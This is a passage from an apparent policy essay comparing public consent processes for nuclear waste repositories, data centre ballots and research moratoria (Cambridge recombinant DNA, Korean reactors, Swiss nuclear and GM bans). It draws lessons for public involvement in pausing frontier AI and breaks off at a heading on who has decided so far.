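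The NWMO needed a second partner in the north-west, the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, because the site is on its traditional territory. The Nation's members voted in November 2024 to go on to the next stage. Its leaders said the vote was consent to detailed study and not yet to the repository itself. The NWMO chose the site ten days after the vote. The selection process had taken nearly 15 years, according to the IAEA's *Working together to find a home for spent fuel*.

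The site is 21 kilometres from the Ojibway community and 43 from Ignace, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Other neighbours also wanted a say. Eagle Lake First Nation went to court, arguing that the site was partly in its territory and that the NWMO had wrongly refused to treat it as a host. In October 2026 the city council of nearby Dryden voted to oppose federal plans to speed up the project, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Canada* (2026).

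Those plans had begun in June 2026, when the federal government started the process of listing the repository as a project of national interest. According to World Nuclear News' *Canadian repository put forward for federal support*, listing would give confidence that the main federal permits will be granted, and regulators would focus on "how" the project should proceed rather than "whether" it should. The law requires the government to consult affected Indigenous peoples before listing a project, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada Initiates Process to List Major Projects under the Building Canada Act* (2026).

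Critics objected to the description of the project as well as to its speed. Brennain Lloyd of the environmental group Northwatch told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that the official notice described a 160-year project, which would leave out any assessment of long-term safety (Law, *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project*, 2026). The public had until 26 October to comment, and in early November the government extended the deadline (Melgund Recreation, *Ottawa Extends Public Consultation on Nuclear Waste Project Designation*, 2026).

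The listing doesn't cancel local consent, and the NWMO has promised to submit the project to the Ojibway nation's own approval process. But in 2024 people agreed to continue on the understanding that independent regulators could still refuse the project. If the government nearly guarantees the permits before the studies are complete, it changes what those people agreed to. Communities asked to volunteer for later projects may take this into account when they decide.

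### Britain: a veto that keeps working

In 2008, on the advice of its committee on radioactive waste (CoRWM), the British government invited communities to volunteer to host a nuclear waste site. Only councils in Cumbria volunteered, and most of Britain's high-activity waste was already at Sellafield, in Cumbria.

A poll of 3,000 Cumbrians in 2012 found 53 per cent in favour of joining the search for a repository site and a third against. In the borough of Copeland, which includes Sellafield, 68 per cent were in favour. Outside the two boroughs that might host the repository, 50 per cent were in favour and 35 per cent against, according to World Nuclear News' *Cumbrians back repository site search*. Supporters mostly mentioned jobs and the fact that the waste was already nearby.

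In January 2013 both boroughs wanted to continue, but the procedure also required the county's agreement, and the county council's cabinet voted seven to three against. The council's leader, Eddie Martin, said that the waste should go to "the safest place, not the easiest", and doubted that Cumbria's geology was suitable. BBC's *Cumbria nuclear project rejected by councillors* reports that members also worried about whether they would have a legal right to withdraw later, and about the reputation of the Lake District, on which tourism depends. The cabinet rejected a search that more Cumbrians supported than opposed, although people who accept a search may still dislike the repository.

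The government reviewed its procedure and paid for workshops with members of the public and interested organisations. Participants insisted that the "local community" must be heard but struggled to say who belonged to it, according to Participedia, an online collection of such exercises. The government responded by taking away a single council's power to end the search when several councils are involved. Under the later rules, Cumbria County Council could not have stopped the process by itself.

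The new rules didn't produce many more volunteers. In Yorkshire, the local council left a month after a working group formed. In Lincolnshire, the talks lasted almost four years. Martin Hill, the county council's then leader, said in Lincolnshire County Council's *County council set to withdraw from nuclear waste facility group* that the council had joined in 2021 with "an open mind" because he expected residents to decide. The site discussed at that point was a disused gas terminal on the coast at Theddlethorpe. Nuclear Waste Services later moved the proposal to land further inland, between two villages.

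Hill announced that he intended to leave. Another party, Reform UK, took over the council after an election in May 2025 and voted in June to withdraw. The district council had already decided to withdraw, so the search ended. The BBC's *Nuclear waste storage plan thrown out after vote* describes residents who had been unable to sell their houses while they waited. Nuclear Waste Services had given £2 million to local projects, but this had not won people over.

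The Lincolnshire veto worked, in that a community that didn't want the repository will not get one. But the long wait also did harm. The procedure delays the vote so that residents can learn what is planned, and making a plan definite enough to vote on takes years. A quick poll after six months would have spared Lincolnshire much of the distress, though early polls could also end some searches before residents knew much about them.

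By November 2026 only west Cumbria remained under consideration. Cooper (2026) reported for the BBC in *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* that Nuclear Waste Services had advised ministers in May on where to drill, but the government had neither published the advice nor announced a decision. David Moore, a councillor whose ward includes Sellafield, feared that the community would "get frustrated and walk away". Environmental groups had quit one of the two Cumbrian partnerships in July for the opposite reason, according to Cavanagh (2026) in *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks*.

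Britain's search for a nuclear waste site now depends on the continued consent of the one area left, in Cumbria. This strengthens Cumbria's position in negotiations over money. But if boreholes show that the rock is unsuitable, as the county's leaders suspected in 2013, the government will find that harder to accept because it has no other candidate area.

### The South Australian citizens' jury of 2016

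South Australia considered whether to look for a site at all. It mines uranium but has no nuclear power stations. In May 2016 a royal commission recommended that the state store other countries' spent fuel for payment, and estimated that this could earn more than A$100 billion after costs. The premier, Jay Weatherill, was interested, and his government organised two citizens' juries. The first, with about 50 members, identified the questions the public should discuss. The second, with about 350 members, was one of the largest ever held.

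The second jury met for six days in October and November 2016. The government asked the jurors under what circumstances, if any, South Australia could pursue the opportunity to store and dispose of nuclear waste from other countries. The words "if any" meant they could reject the idea outright. Two-thirds of the jurors did not want to pursue it under any circumstances, and the other third would have accepted it with conditions.

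The majority cited the lack of consent from Aboriginal communities, many of whose representatives had told the jury that they would never consent. British nuclear tests at Maralinga in the 1950s and 1960s had already contaminated Aboriginal land in the state. Jurors also thought the economic forecast relied on too many uncertain assumptions, and they doubted that the state government could manage such a project safely and within its budget.

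Most of these objections had little to do with the physics of waste disposal. A jury in a state with a more trusted government might have reached a different conclusion from the same technical evidence. South Australia also had not produced the waste, whereas Finland and Sweden had to find sites for their own.

Weatherill did not accept the jury's verdict as final and proposed a statewide referendum, followed by a veto for any Aboriginal community whose land was affected. But the opposition had already come out against the plan, and he said he would not hold a referendum without its support. In June 2017 he declared the plan dead. The jury influenced this outcome, although the opposition's withdrawal might have been enough to end the plan on its own. If the government had only wanted to share the blame for an unpopular decision, it probably would not have asked a question that the jury could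 answer with a plain no.

### Why some places agreed

| Place | Nuclear industry nearby? | Who could refuse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurajoki, Finland | Yes | Municipal council | Consent in 2000; repository nearly open |
| Storuman and Malå, Sweden | No | Municipality, after a local vote | Refusals in 1995 and 1997 |
| Östhammar, Sweden | Yes | Municipal council | Consent in 2020 |
| Ignace and Wabigoon Lake, Canada | No | Both communities | Consent to further stages in 2024 |
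| West Cumbria, 2008 to 2013 | Yes | Boroughs and county | County refused |
| Lincolnshire | No | District and county together | Withdrawal in 2025 |
| Yucca Mountain, US | Nuclear weapons test site, but no power stations in the state | The state, unless Congress overrode it | Stalled |
| South Australia | Uranium mines | State government | Plan dropped in 2017 |

Familiarity with the industry seems to help. Moore said that the conversation in west Cumbria was different because "we're already the hosts of the waste", according to BEC Business Cluster's *Which rural area will take the UK's nuclear waste?*. A repository may make existing waste safer for people near Sellafield, but it would have introduced a new danger for people in Lincolnshire. Nuclear towns also have residents who work in the industry and can explain it to their neighbours. Yet Ignace was much keener than South Bruce, which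 has a power station next door, so familiarity is neither necessary nor enough.

A real veto makes it safer for a council to enter talks. The Cumbrian cabinet's worry about its right to withdraw suggests that councils will leave early if they suspect they can't leave later. But councils also use their vetoes, and Britain, which offers a generous one, still has no site. The veto probably explains why the Finnish and Swedish projects met so little resistance once the councils had agreed, but it explains much less about why they agreed.

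Trust in the regulator is harder to measure. Finland's radiation safety authority has a good reputation, and Swedish municipalities could pay for independent advice. In South Australia, distrust of the government was one of the main reasons for refusing. Trust also differs between these countries for reasons unrelated to nuclear waste, so the siting procedure probably does not explain all of the difference.

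Payments have mixed effects on local consent. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village under consideration for a nuclear waste repository. About 51 per cent were willing to accept it, but only about 25 per cent were when the question included an offer of yearly compensation. The researchers concluded that payment had weakened people's sense of civic duty. But the village accepted the project in a 1994 vote, with compensation on offer. Payment probably does most harm when it looks like a bribe for taking a risk, and least when the community receives it whether or not it agrees, as in Sweden.

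The definition of "local" alone may decide the outcome. In several cases, the people closest to a site were more willing to accept it than those a little further away. Copeland's borough council voted in favour, but Cumbria's county council voted against. Wolfenschiessen accepted a proposed repository, but voters in the surrounding canton rejected the project in 1995 and again in 2002. The commissioners of Nye County, where Yucca Mountain is located, have generally supported continuing the project, which the state of Nevada opposes. The nearest community gets most of the jobs and money, while the wider region shares the traffic and the damage to its reputation.

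Current English rules favour the smaller area. The final test will cover the wards that contain the repository or its supporting works, and those where it has direct physical effects. It will also cover wards with new transport links, as far as the nearest port, railhead or main road. People further along an existing railway will have no vote, even if waste trains pass their houses every week.

#### Volunteers are unusual places

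A repository needs only one willing community, so successful siting is weak evidence of what most people think. Suppose 285 of a country's 300 municipalities, or 95 per cent, would refuse one. A government that invited all 300 could still find 15 candidates, and the one that finally accepted might do so by a large majority.

The same selection makes the procedure itself hard to judge. Eurajoki may have agreed because it had a veto, or because it was the kind of place that would have agreed anyway. Only a few countries have completed a search, and they differ in size, wealth and politics. Their experience is enough to show that consent can produce a site, which is easy to doubt after Yucca Mountain, but not how often it will. Macfarlane, a former head of America's nuclear regulator, told Owens that finding a willing community is harder than finding suitable rock.

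### American votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction in various ways, according to a count by the business broadcaster CNBC, reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Nearly all the votes went against the industry. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). A large data centre was already under construction near Harwood by the end of 2025, so voters there may have felt they had less to decide, though one town isn't enough evidence to establish this.

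Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. People near existing data centres also often complain about noise from cooling equipment. These are ordinary objections to a large industrial building, and they are more like the worries about traffic, landscape and house prices in Lincolnshire than like arguments about AI.

Local measures on data centres usually reach the ballot because residents have organised against a project or a council is responding to a dispute. Places that welcome data centres have little reason to hold a vote, so the industry's defeats do not mean that nearly every American town would reject one. The selection bias is the opposite for nuclear waste, where the willing places come forward. Within each town that votes on data centres, though, every voter can take part, so the results are much better evidence of local opinion than responses to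 an open call would be.

Several conditions that helped nuclear projects are weaker for data centres. A nuclear site employs thousands of people for decades, whereas a data centre needs many builders but relatively few permanent staff, so familiarity may do less to build local support. Loudoun County in Virginia has more data centres than almost anywhere else and earns a great deal of tax from them, but in 2025 its leaders ended the automatic right to build new ones on suitably zoned land. Developers have often asked local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, so residents learn of a project late. This resembles the "decide, announce, defend" method that failed for British nuclear waste.

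The question of who counts as local will also come up again with data centres. A town can collect the taxes from a data centre while households across the region help pay for new power lines. A vote limited to the town gives those other households no say in a cost they share, but a regional vote could let people 100 kilometres away block a project that nearby residents want.

#### What these votes can and cannot say about frontier AI

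A vote against a data centre is a poor measure of opinion on frontier AI. Someone who uses a chatbot all day may vote no because the centre would be built behind her house. Her neighbour may want companies to stop training stronger models and still vote yes, because the taxes would pay for a school. Similar centres also store photographs, stream films, run existing models and train new ones, and voters aren't asked to distinguish between these uses.

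Local refusals can still affect the pace of AI because training needs large amounts of computing power in suitable places. A single refusal matters little if a company can build in the next county. The effect grows when many places refuse at once, or when the places that refuse have spare electricity that others lack. Companies then have to wait, pay more or build abroad. One willing town is enough for a nuclear waste site, but an industry that wants hundreds of data centres needs many.

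Even a severe shortage of data centres might not slow frontier training much at first. A company short of computers can raise its prices or limit customers' use, and reserve its machines for training. Local votes against data centres could therefore restrict access to existing models before they delay stronger ones, which is roughly the opposite of what someone worried about frontier AI would want.

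Towns could adapt the nuclear procedure to get a better choice than a late vote for or against. A developer would publish its expected use of power and water before buying land, pay for experts chosen by the town, and accept a binding vote before construction began. This need not take 15 years, because a data centre doesn't have to contain anything for thousands of years and its owner can eventually remove it. The vote would settle only whether the town wanted the building, so residents would have to be asked separately whether they wanted companies to train stronger models.

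## Pauses put to the public: Cambridge, South Korea and Switzerland

A local veto stops one building, but some governments have halted a whole field of research or type of construction while the public considered whether it should go ahead. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in South Korea, work stopped for a few months while a panel of citizens studied the question. Both panels recommended that the work continue. In Switzerland, voters imposed moratoriums lasting years on new nuclear plants and on GM crops. They approved the GM moratorium for five years, and it is now due to last 25.

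### Cambridge, 1976 to 1977

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, combines DNA from different organisms. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some of these experiments because they feared, for example, that harmless bacteria might acquire genes that cause cancer. Participants at the Asilomar meeting in February 1975 proposed precautions for the experiments. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on those proposals. The guidelines defined four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 for the safest experiments to P4 for the most dangerous.

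Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a public hearing on the research. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Experiments at the two lower levels could continue.

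The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected a suggestion to combine supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a suggested board of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted he could find many experts without a fixed opinion.

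Sullivan chose nine residents instead. They included a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a businessman who had once been mayor, a former councillor and a public health nurse. None had experience of biological research, according to Cambridge Day, a local news site, though one was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases and the first chairman was the city's health commissioner. Sullivan picked people who were already active in the city's public life, so they were not a cross-section of its residents.

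The board had to say whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. That question left out some of the wider arguments about gene splicing, such as whether people should redesign living things at all and who would profit from it. The board could hire consultants, inspect laboratory plans and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports from their safety committees.

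Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took more than four. It met twice a week, heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Few later panels have spent nearly as long. The 462 Canadians who discussed nuclear waste in 2004, for example, had nine hours each.

In December 1976 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. The biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both told The Harvard Crimson that they were impressed with the board's work. Vellucci still proposed a complete ban. When that failed, he joined the rest of the council in voting for the board's rules, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The vote on 7 February 1977 was 9 to 0.

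The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) set these main conditions:

- Everyone doing recombinant DNA research in the city had to follow the NIH guidelines.
- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train its laboratory staff.
- Its safety committee had to include at least one community representative with no ties to the institution, whom a city health board would approve.
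- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened host organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.
- Institutions had to check, as far as they could, whether these organisms had escaped into their workers' bodies, and report any unusual illness.
- A new city committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories.
- Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratory.
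- Nobody could do experiments that needed more than P3 containment with these weakened organisms.

The first condition mattered because the NIH guidelines covered only researchers with NIH funding. A private company in Cambridge could have ignored them until the council made them local law.

The moratorium lasted seven months instead of three, but it caused little disruption because Harvard had not yet built its laboratory and biologists could carry on with less risky experiments. Cambridge is therefore weak evidence of how a city would behave if a pause put thousands of people out of work. The board also had reason to reach agreement, because the council might have banned the research if the members did not produce acceptable rules, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

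In 1980 the council revived the board to consider manufacturing that used recombinant DNA (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The oversight committee still exists under a slightly different name (City of Cambridge, 2022, *Recombinant DNA Ordinance*). Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and other university towns also worked out local rules.

Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Issues in Science and Technology largely credits public participation for the trust that made this possible. Clear rules may well have reassured investors, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies anyway. The safer conclusion is that a seven-month delay and a strict ordinance did not drive the industry away.

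### South Korea, 2017

The Korean pause cost much more. Moon Jae-in became president in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power and stop work on two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The reactors were nearly 30 per cent complete and had already cost about $1.4 billion. After protests from builders and local people who expected jobs, Moon offered to let the public decide. The state-owned company building the reactors suspended work in July and expected the three-month stop to cost it about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

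A government-appointed committee organised a deliberative poll. Participedia describes the steps:

1. The committee surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part.
2. It drew 500 of these by lottery, balanced by sex, age and opinion on the reactors.
3. An orientation meeting on 16 September drew 478 of them.
4. Participants received a 70-page book, in which each side had written a chapter. Half the copies put the case for the reactors first, and half put the case against first. Nuclear experts checked the figures but not the arguments.
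5. Participants could also watch 11 online lectures and put questions to experts from both sides.
6. On 13 to 15 October, 471 people met for a final weekend of presentations and discussions in groups of nine or ten.

Support for finishing the reactors rose throughout, but so did support for cancelling them:

| Survey | Finish | Cancel | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, by telephone | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
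| Third, at the start of the final weekend | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Fourth, at the end | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Fourth, with no "undecided" option | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

The second survey did not ask this question. Among people who had an opinion, support for finishing the reactors rose only from 57 per cent in the first survey to 59.5 per cent at the end. Deliberation mostly helped undecided people make up their minds, and they divided in roughly the same proportions as everyone else. Individuals may still have switched in both directions, and the committee's chairman said support for the reactors had grown fastest among people in their 20s and 30s.

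The chairman of the Korean Nuclear Society thought the change showed that nuclear workers should explain themselves to more people. That is a version of the deficit model, and the figures give it little support, since the same information also increased the share who wanted to cancel. The Japanese government held a similar exercise, a deliberative poll, in 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, and support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly, according to Matsui (2020).

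Critics of the Korean process said Moon had pressured participants to vote for cancellation by stopping construction first. If he did, the pressure was not enough to change the result. Participants complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people to talk, especially as each group had to spend part of it agreeing on questions for the experts.

The order of speakers may also have affected some answers. In *Compensation to Local Residents*, Kim and Yim (2018) studied what participants wrote when the last survey asked what the government should do next. Many called for help for people living near the reactors. The teaching materials had hardly mentioned this, but the campaigners against the reactors had raised it in a presentation just before the survey. Kim and Yim conclude that what participants heard last strongly influenced them. The campaigners lost the main vote by 19 points,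 so a late presentation probably didn't decide the result, but it could decide a closer vote.

#### What the panel settled and what it did not

The last survey also covered nuclear power in general. Of the participants, 53.2 per cent wanted South Korea to reduce its reliance on nuclear power, 35.5 per cent wanted to keep it at the current level and 9.7 per cent wanted to increase it. Many participants must therefore have supported both finishing the two reactors and building fewer in future. A survey that only asked whether people were for or against nuclear power would not have shown this.

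Moon accepted both results within days. He restarted construction and kept his policy against further new reactors. He had promised to stop the reactors, and he asked people who had supported that promise to accept the recommendation, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. Some did so reluctantly. A supporter of the phase-out called the decision "ridiculous" in The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*.

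The panel's decision on the two reactors has lasted. The regulator licensed the first, since renamed Saeul 3, at the end of 2025. But the panel's general recommendation to use less nuclear power did not last. Yoon Suk-yeol, who became president in May 2022, abandoned the phase-out and revived two other reactors that Moon had shelved. In January 2026 the next government, led by Moon's own party, confirmed plans for two more.

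No panel had advised Yoon to do this, but he had campaigned on it and won. A panel can settle a particular project because reversing the decision becomes more expensive as construction proceeds. A recommendation about long-term policy lacks that protection, so a new government can easily drop it.

### Switzerland's ten-year halt on new nuclear plants

In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment. To pass, the amendment needs a majority of both voters and cantons. Opponents of nuclear power launched two such initiatives after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and both came to a vote on 23 September 1990. 53 per cent of voters rejected a phase-out of nuclear power, but 54.5 per cent accepted a ten-year halt to new plants.

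The milder proposal received about 130,000 more votes, enough for it to pass while the other failed. Menzi (2010), in *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg*, reports a survey of voters after the ballot. Supporters of the halt mentioned the risks of nuclear power and their wish for a ten-year "pause for thought" to explore other energy sources. The campaigners had stressed that a pause would not rule out a return to nuclear power if electricity ran short.

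For ten years the authorities could not license the construction or operation of any nuclear power or heating plant that had not received its federal building permit by 30 September 1986. The five existing reactors kept running, and the halt did not cover research. The government had warned that the halt would cut Switzerland off from technical progress.

The halt expired in September 2000. In May 2003, 58 per cent of voters rejected an initiative to impose another, and 66 per cent rejected a second attempt at a phase-out. Power companies waited until 2008 to apply to build three new plants. The government suspended those applications after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. In 2017, 58 per cent of voters approved an energy law that banned new plants from January 2018, with no end date.

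Switzerland's ban on new nuclear reactors may not last. Parliament voted to lift it in June 2026 (News.at, *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf*, 2026). Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum and said they had collected more than 131,800 (World Nuclear News, *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors*, 2026). The referendum will be held on 28 February 2027 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*). In an online poll in September 2024, 53 per cent favoured lifting the ban.

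Swiss voters stopped new plants four years after Chernobyl, declined to stop them again 17 years after it, and banned them six years after Fukushima. The accidents seem to have influenced the votes for some years before their effect faded. If an AI disaster led to a vote on a pause, the result might likewise reflect the disaster more than settled opinion. But Swiss voters may also have changed their minds for good reasons, such as concern about the climate or dependence on imported energy.

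### How a five-year halt on GM crops became 25 years

On 27 November 2005, 55.7 per cent of Swiss voters accepted an initiative for farming without genetic engineering, with a majority in every canton. For five years, it banned the marketing of GM seeds and plants for farming, gardening and forestry, and of GM animals for food production. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021), supporters mainly wanted Swiss farmers to be able to sell their produce as GM-free, and most of the public disliked GM food. The government also expected the five years to produce new scientific evidence and better rules to protect ordinary crops.

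Under the moratorium, scientists could still work with GM organisms in laboratories and greenhouses, and could test GM plants in fields with a permit. Companies could also apply to import GM food and animal feed. Switzerland has authorised one GM soya and three kinds of GM maize for these uses, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the government's expert committee on biosafety (SECB).

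Parliament has extended the moratorium five times:

| Decision | New end date | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, 2010 | November 2013 | More time for science |
| Parliament, 2013 | November 2017 | Public opposition, and the value of a GM-free label for Swiss farming |
| Parliament, 2017 | December 2021 | The same |
| Parliament, 2022 | December 2025 | Unanswered questions about gene editing |
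| Parliament, 2025 | December 2030 | A law on gene-edited plants was not ready |

The reasons for the moratorium changed when the scientific evidence arrived. After the vote, Switzerland started a national research programme of about 30 projects on the benefits and risks of GM plants. In 2012 the programme reported finding no particular danger to health or the environment. Parliament extended the moratorium the following year anyway, because farmers valued the label and the public still opposed GM crops. Those reasons are legitimate, but more safety research cannot remove them.

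Parliament also stopped preparing for the moratorium to end. In 2016 the government proposed rules that would have let farmers grow GM crops in special zones, separate from other crops. Parliament rejected them and deleted its earlier instruction to the government to write such rules. Letting the moratorium expire would then have left farmers without detailed rules for growing GM and other crops side by side, which gave parliament another reason to extend it.

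Hardly anyone with influence over the decision has pressed hard to end the Swiss pause. When the government consulted on the fourth extension, 80 per cent of the 116 organisations and authorities that gave a view supported it, including all 25 cantons that replied. Business groups and the biosafety committee opposed it. Several scientific bodies declined to take a position and said the decision did not rest on scientific criteria.

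The Swiss National Council's Committee for Science, Education and Culture found in *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024) that the country's moratorium on genetic engineering had so far had no noticeable effect on the economy. The United States and Canada had called it protectionist and contrary to world trade rules. The committee proposed extending the moratorium by only two years, to give the government time to finish a law on gene-edited plants, but parliament extended it by five.

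Switzerland now faces pressure from abroad to change its policy. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted rules that exempt some gene-edited plants from the EU's strict GM law, according to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026). The Swiss moratorium covers such plants, and Switzerland buys much of its seed from the EU. The industry association scienceindustries said the same day, in *Nach Verabschiedung der EU-Regeln für neue Züchtungsverfahren* (2026), that the Swiss government's draft law was so strict that farmers would hardly be able to use the new techniques. Campaigners against GM crops want Switzerland to keep its own rules and have been collecting signatures for another initiative. They admitted in April, in their magazine published by SAG (2026), that they were worried about whether the initiative would succeed.

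A moratorium on frontier AI with the Swiss research exemption would stop companies from releasing new models but not from building them. The exemption would have a very different effect on AI than on GM crops. A scientist who tests GM wheat in a small field has not put it on the market, but a company that trains a stronger model for research has already created what people worry about, and might use it internally without ever selling it.

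### Four more votes and an inquiry

Other countries have put similar questions to the public, with longer or shorter effects:

| Case | Question | Result | What followed | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Should the finished Zwentendorf nuclear plant start up? | 50.5% no | Parliament banned nuclear power within weeks | None; the ban still stands |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Which of three plans for leaving nuclear power? | 39% and 39% for the leading two, 19% for the third | Parliament decided to close all reactors by 2010 | It dropped the date in 1997 and later allowed new reactors |
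| Italy, November 1987 | Repeal three laws that supported nuclear power? | 72% to 81% yes | The government closed the remaining plants by 1990 | A later government planned new plants |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal the law that allowed new plants? | 94% yes | The plans ended | The government proposed a new nuclear law in 2025 |
| New Zealand, 2000 to 2001 | What should the country do about GM? (public inquiry) | Proceed with caution | Two-year halt to commercial releases | The halt expired in October 2003 |

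Austrians voted by a margin of about 30,000 against opening a completed nuclear power station, which has never run. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people who had nothing against the plant probably voted no to get rid of him. He stayed in office and won the next election.

Swedish voters could not choose to keep nuclear power indefinitely, because all three plans on the ballot would have phased it out. The two leading plans differed over how soon to do so and whether to finish reactors already under construction. Parliament's deadline for the phase-out, 2010, was 30 years away, so the politicians who set it would not have to carry it out. By 2010, Sweden had closed only two of its twelve reactors.

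The Italian referendum questions in 1987 concerned the state's power to override local councils, payments to the towns that hosted plants, and the national electricity company's projects abroad. None was directly about closing the existing plants, but the government treated the answers as a general rejection of nuclear power, which was a reasonable reading a year after Chernobyl. In 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94 per cent of voters chose to repeal the law, but turnout was 55 per cent, so they made up only about half of the electorate. Such referendums are valid in Italy only if at least half the electorate takes part, so some supporters of nuclear power probably stayed at home in the hope of invalidating the result.

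New Zealand combined a pause with an inquiry by four appointed commissioners, led by a former chief justice. Researchers and companies agreed to hold back applications to release GM organisms while the commission worked. It received more than 10,000 written public submissions, most of them hostile to GM. As in *GM Nation?*, the people who wrote in had selected themselves. The commission rejected both a GM-free New Zealand and unrestricted use, and advised the country to preserve its options.

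The government then banned commercial releases for two years while officials studied the remaining questions and revised the law. The Green Party made keeping the ban a condition of its support at the 2002 election. Labour won without needing the Greens and let the ban expire on schedule. Nobody has grown a commercial GM crop in New Zealand since, because applicants still have to meet strict tests and many food exporters do not want the crops.

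### What ended the pauses

The two short pauses ended when a panel finished a specific task. The Cambridge council was waiting for a report and the Korean government for a survey, so everybody knew what had to happen before a decision. Both pauses also held up people who were ready to work. Harvard wanted its laboratory, and the Korean builders were losing money every day. The Swiss moratorium on GM crops hurts nobody with much influence, so parliament can keep extending it without much trouble. How much a pause hurts influential people may therefore predict its length better than the date in the law does, though this is based on very few cases.

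An end date can still matter. New Zealand's ban had one, so ministers only had to wait for it to expire. If the ban had been open-ended, they would have needed parliament to repeal it in the middle of a bitter dispute. The Swiss nuclear halt also lapsed automatically, and its supporters had to win a new vote to bring it back, which they lost. The Swiss parliament extended the moratorium on GM crops five times, but each extension needed only an ordinary law and had the support of most of the interested groups.

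Elections ended several of the longer commitments. New governments reversed policies to reduce nuclear power in South Korea in 2022 and in Italy after 2008. Austria's ban is the main exception, and it had the unusual advantage of soon gaining support from all the large parties.

None of these authorities specified in advance a scientific finding that would end the pause. The Swiss wanted to learn more about GM crops but never said what result would be enough to allow them. People who favoured the crops could therefore say in 2012 that the research had answered the question, and opponents could reply that safety had never been the only question. A clear test would have forced both sides to say beforehand how much their positions depended on the evidence, though they would still have disagreed about farming.

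#### Whether anyone used the time to learn

Citizens learned a great deal during the short pauses. The Cambridge board became expert enough to write detailed laboratory rules, and 92 per cent of the Korean participants followed the online lectures. But neither pause was long enough for scientists to do much new research. The Cambridge board had to judge gene splicing on what biologists already knew in 1976, and the Korean panel relied on existing studies of safety and cost.

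The longer Swiss moratorium allowed new research because it exempted field trials, but the research was still difficult. In 2008 masked activists destroyed part of a GM wheat trial near Zurich, and scientists had to spend heavily on fences and guards. Before the 2005 vote, the Swiss Federal Council had warned that uncertain prospects could drive researchers abroad. Even if a company can legally run experiments, it has little reason to develop a crop for a country where farmers are not allowed to plant it.

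#### Whether the work moved elsewhere

Some of the research did leave Cambridge. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert wanted to copy the human insulin gene in bacteria. The NIH guidelines required P4 containment for this experiment, and Cambridge had banned P4 work, so he took his team to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England. The attempt failed for technical reasons. Most Cambridge biologists did not need to go abroad, because the city allowed the great majority of their experiments.

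Voters in Italy and Austria rejected nuclear reactors at home, but both countries continued to depend on reactors abroad. Italy became one of the world's largest electricity importers, and much of its supply came from French reactors. Austria also imports some nuclear power from its neighbours. The Swiss moratorium on GM crops had even less effect on the rest of the world, since farmers in the Americas were already growing them on a huge scale.

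A local pause was often good enough for the people who voted for it, even if the work continued elsewhere. A Swiss farmer who wants a GM-free label does not need Argentina to stop growing GM soya, and a family in Cambridge was safer from a local accident even if the same experiment took place in England. A national pause on frontier AI would give its supporters much less of what they wanted if the training moved abroad, because a dangerous model could affect them wherever a company built it.

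## A public role in decisions to pause frontier AI

By autumn 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were themselves calling for slower progress. Two of the companies then held back a model, and two members of Congress proposed a law to pause the most advanced work. The public had almost no part in any of this, though several researchers and campaigners have suggested ways to include it.

### Who has decided so far

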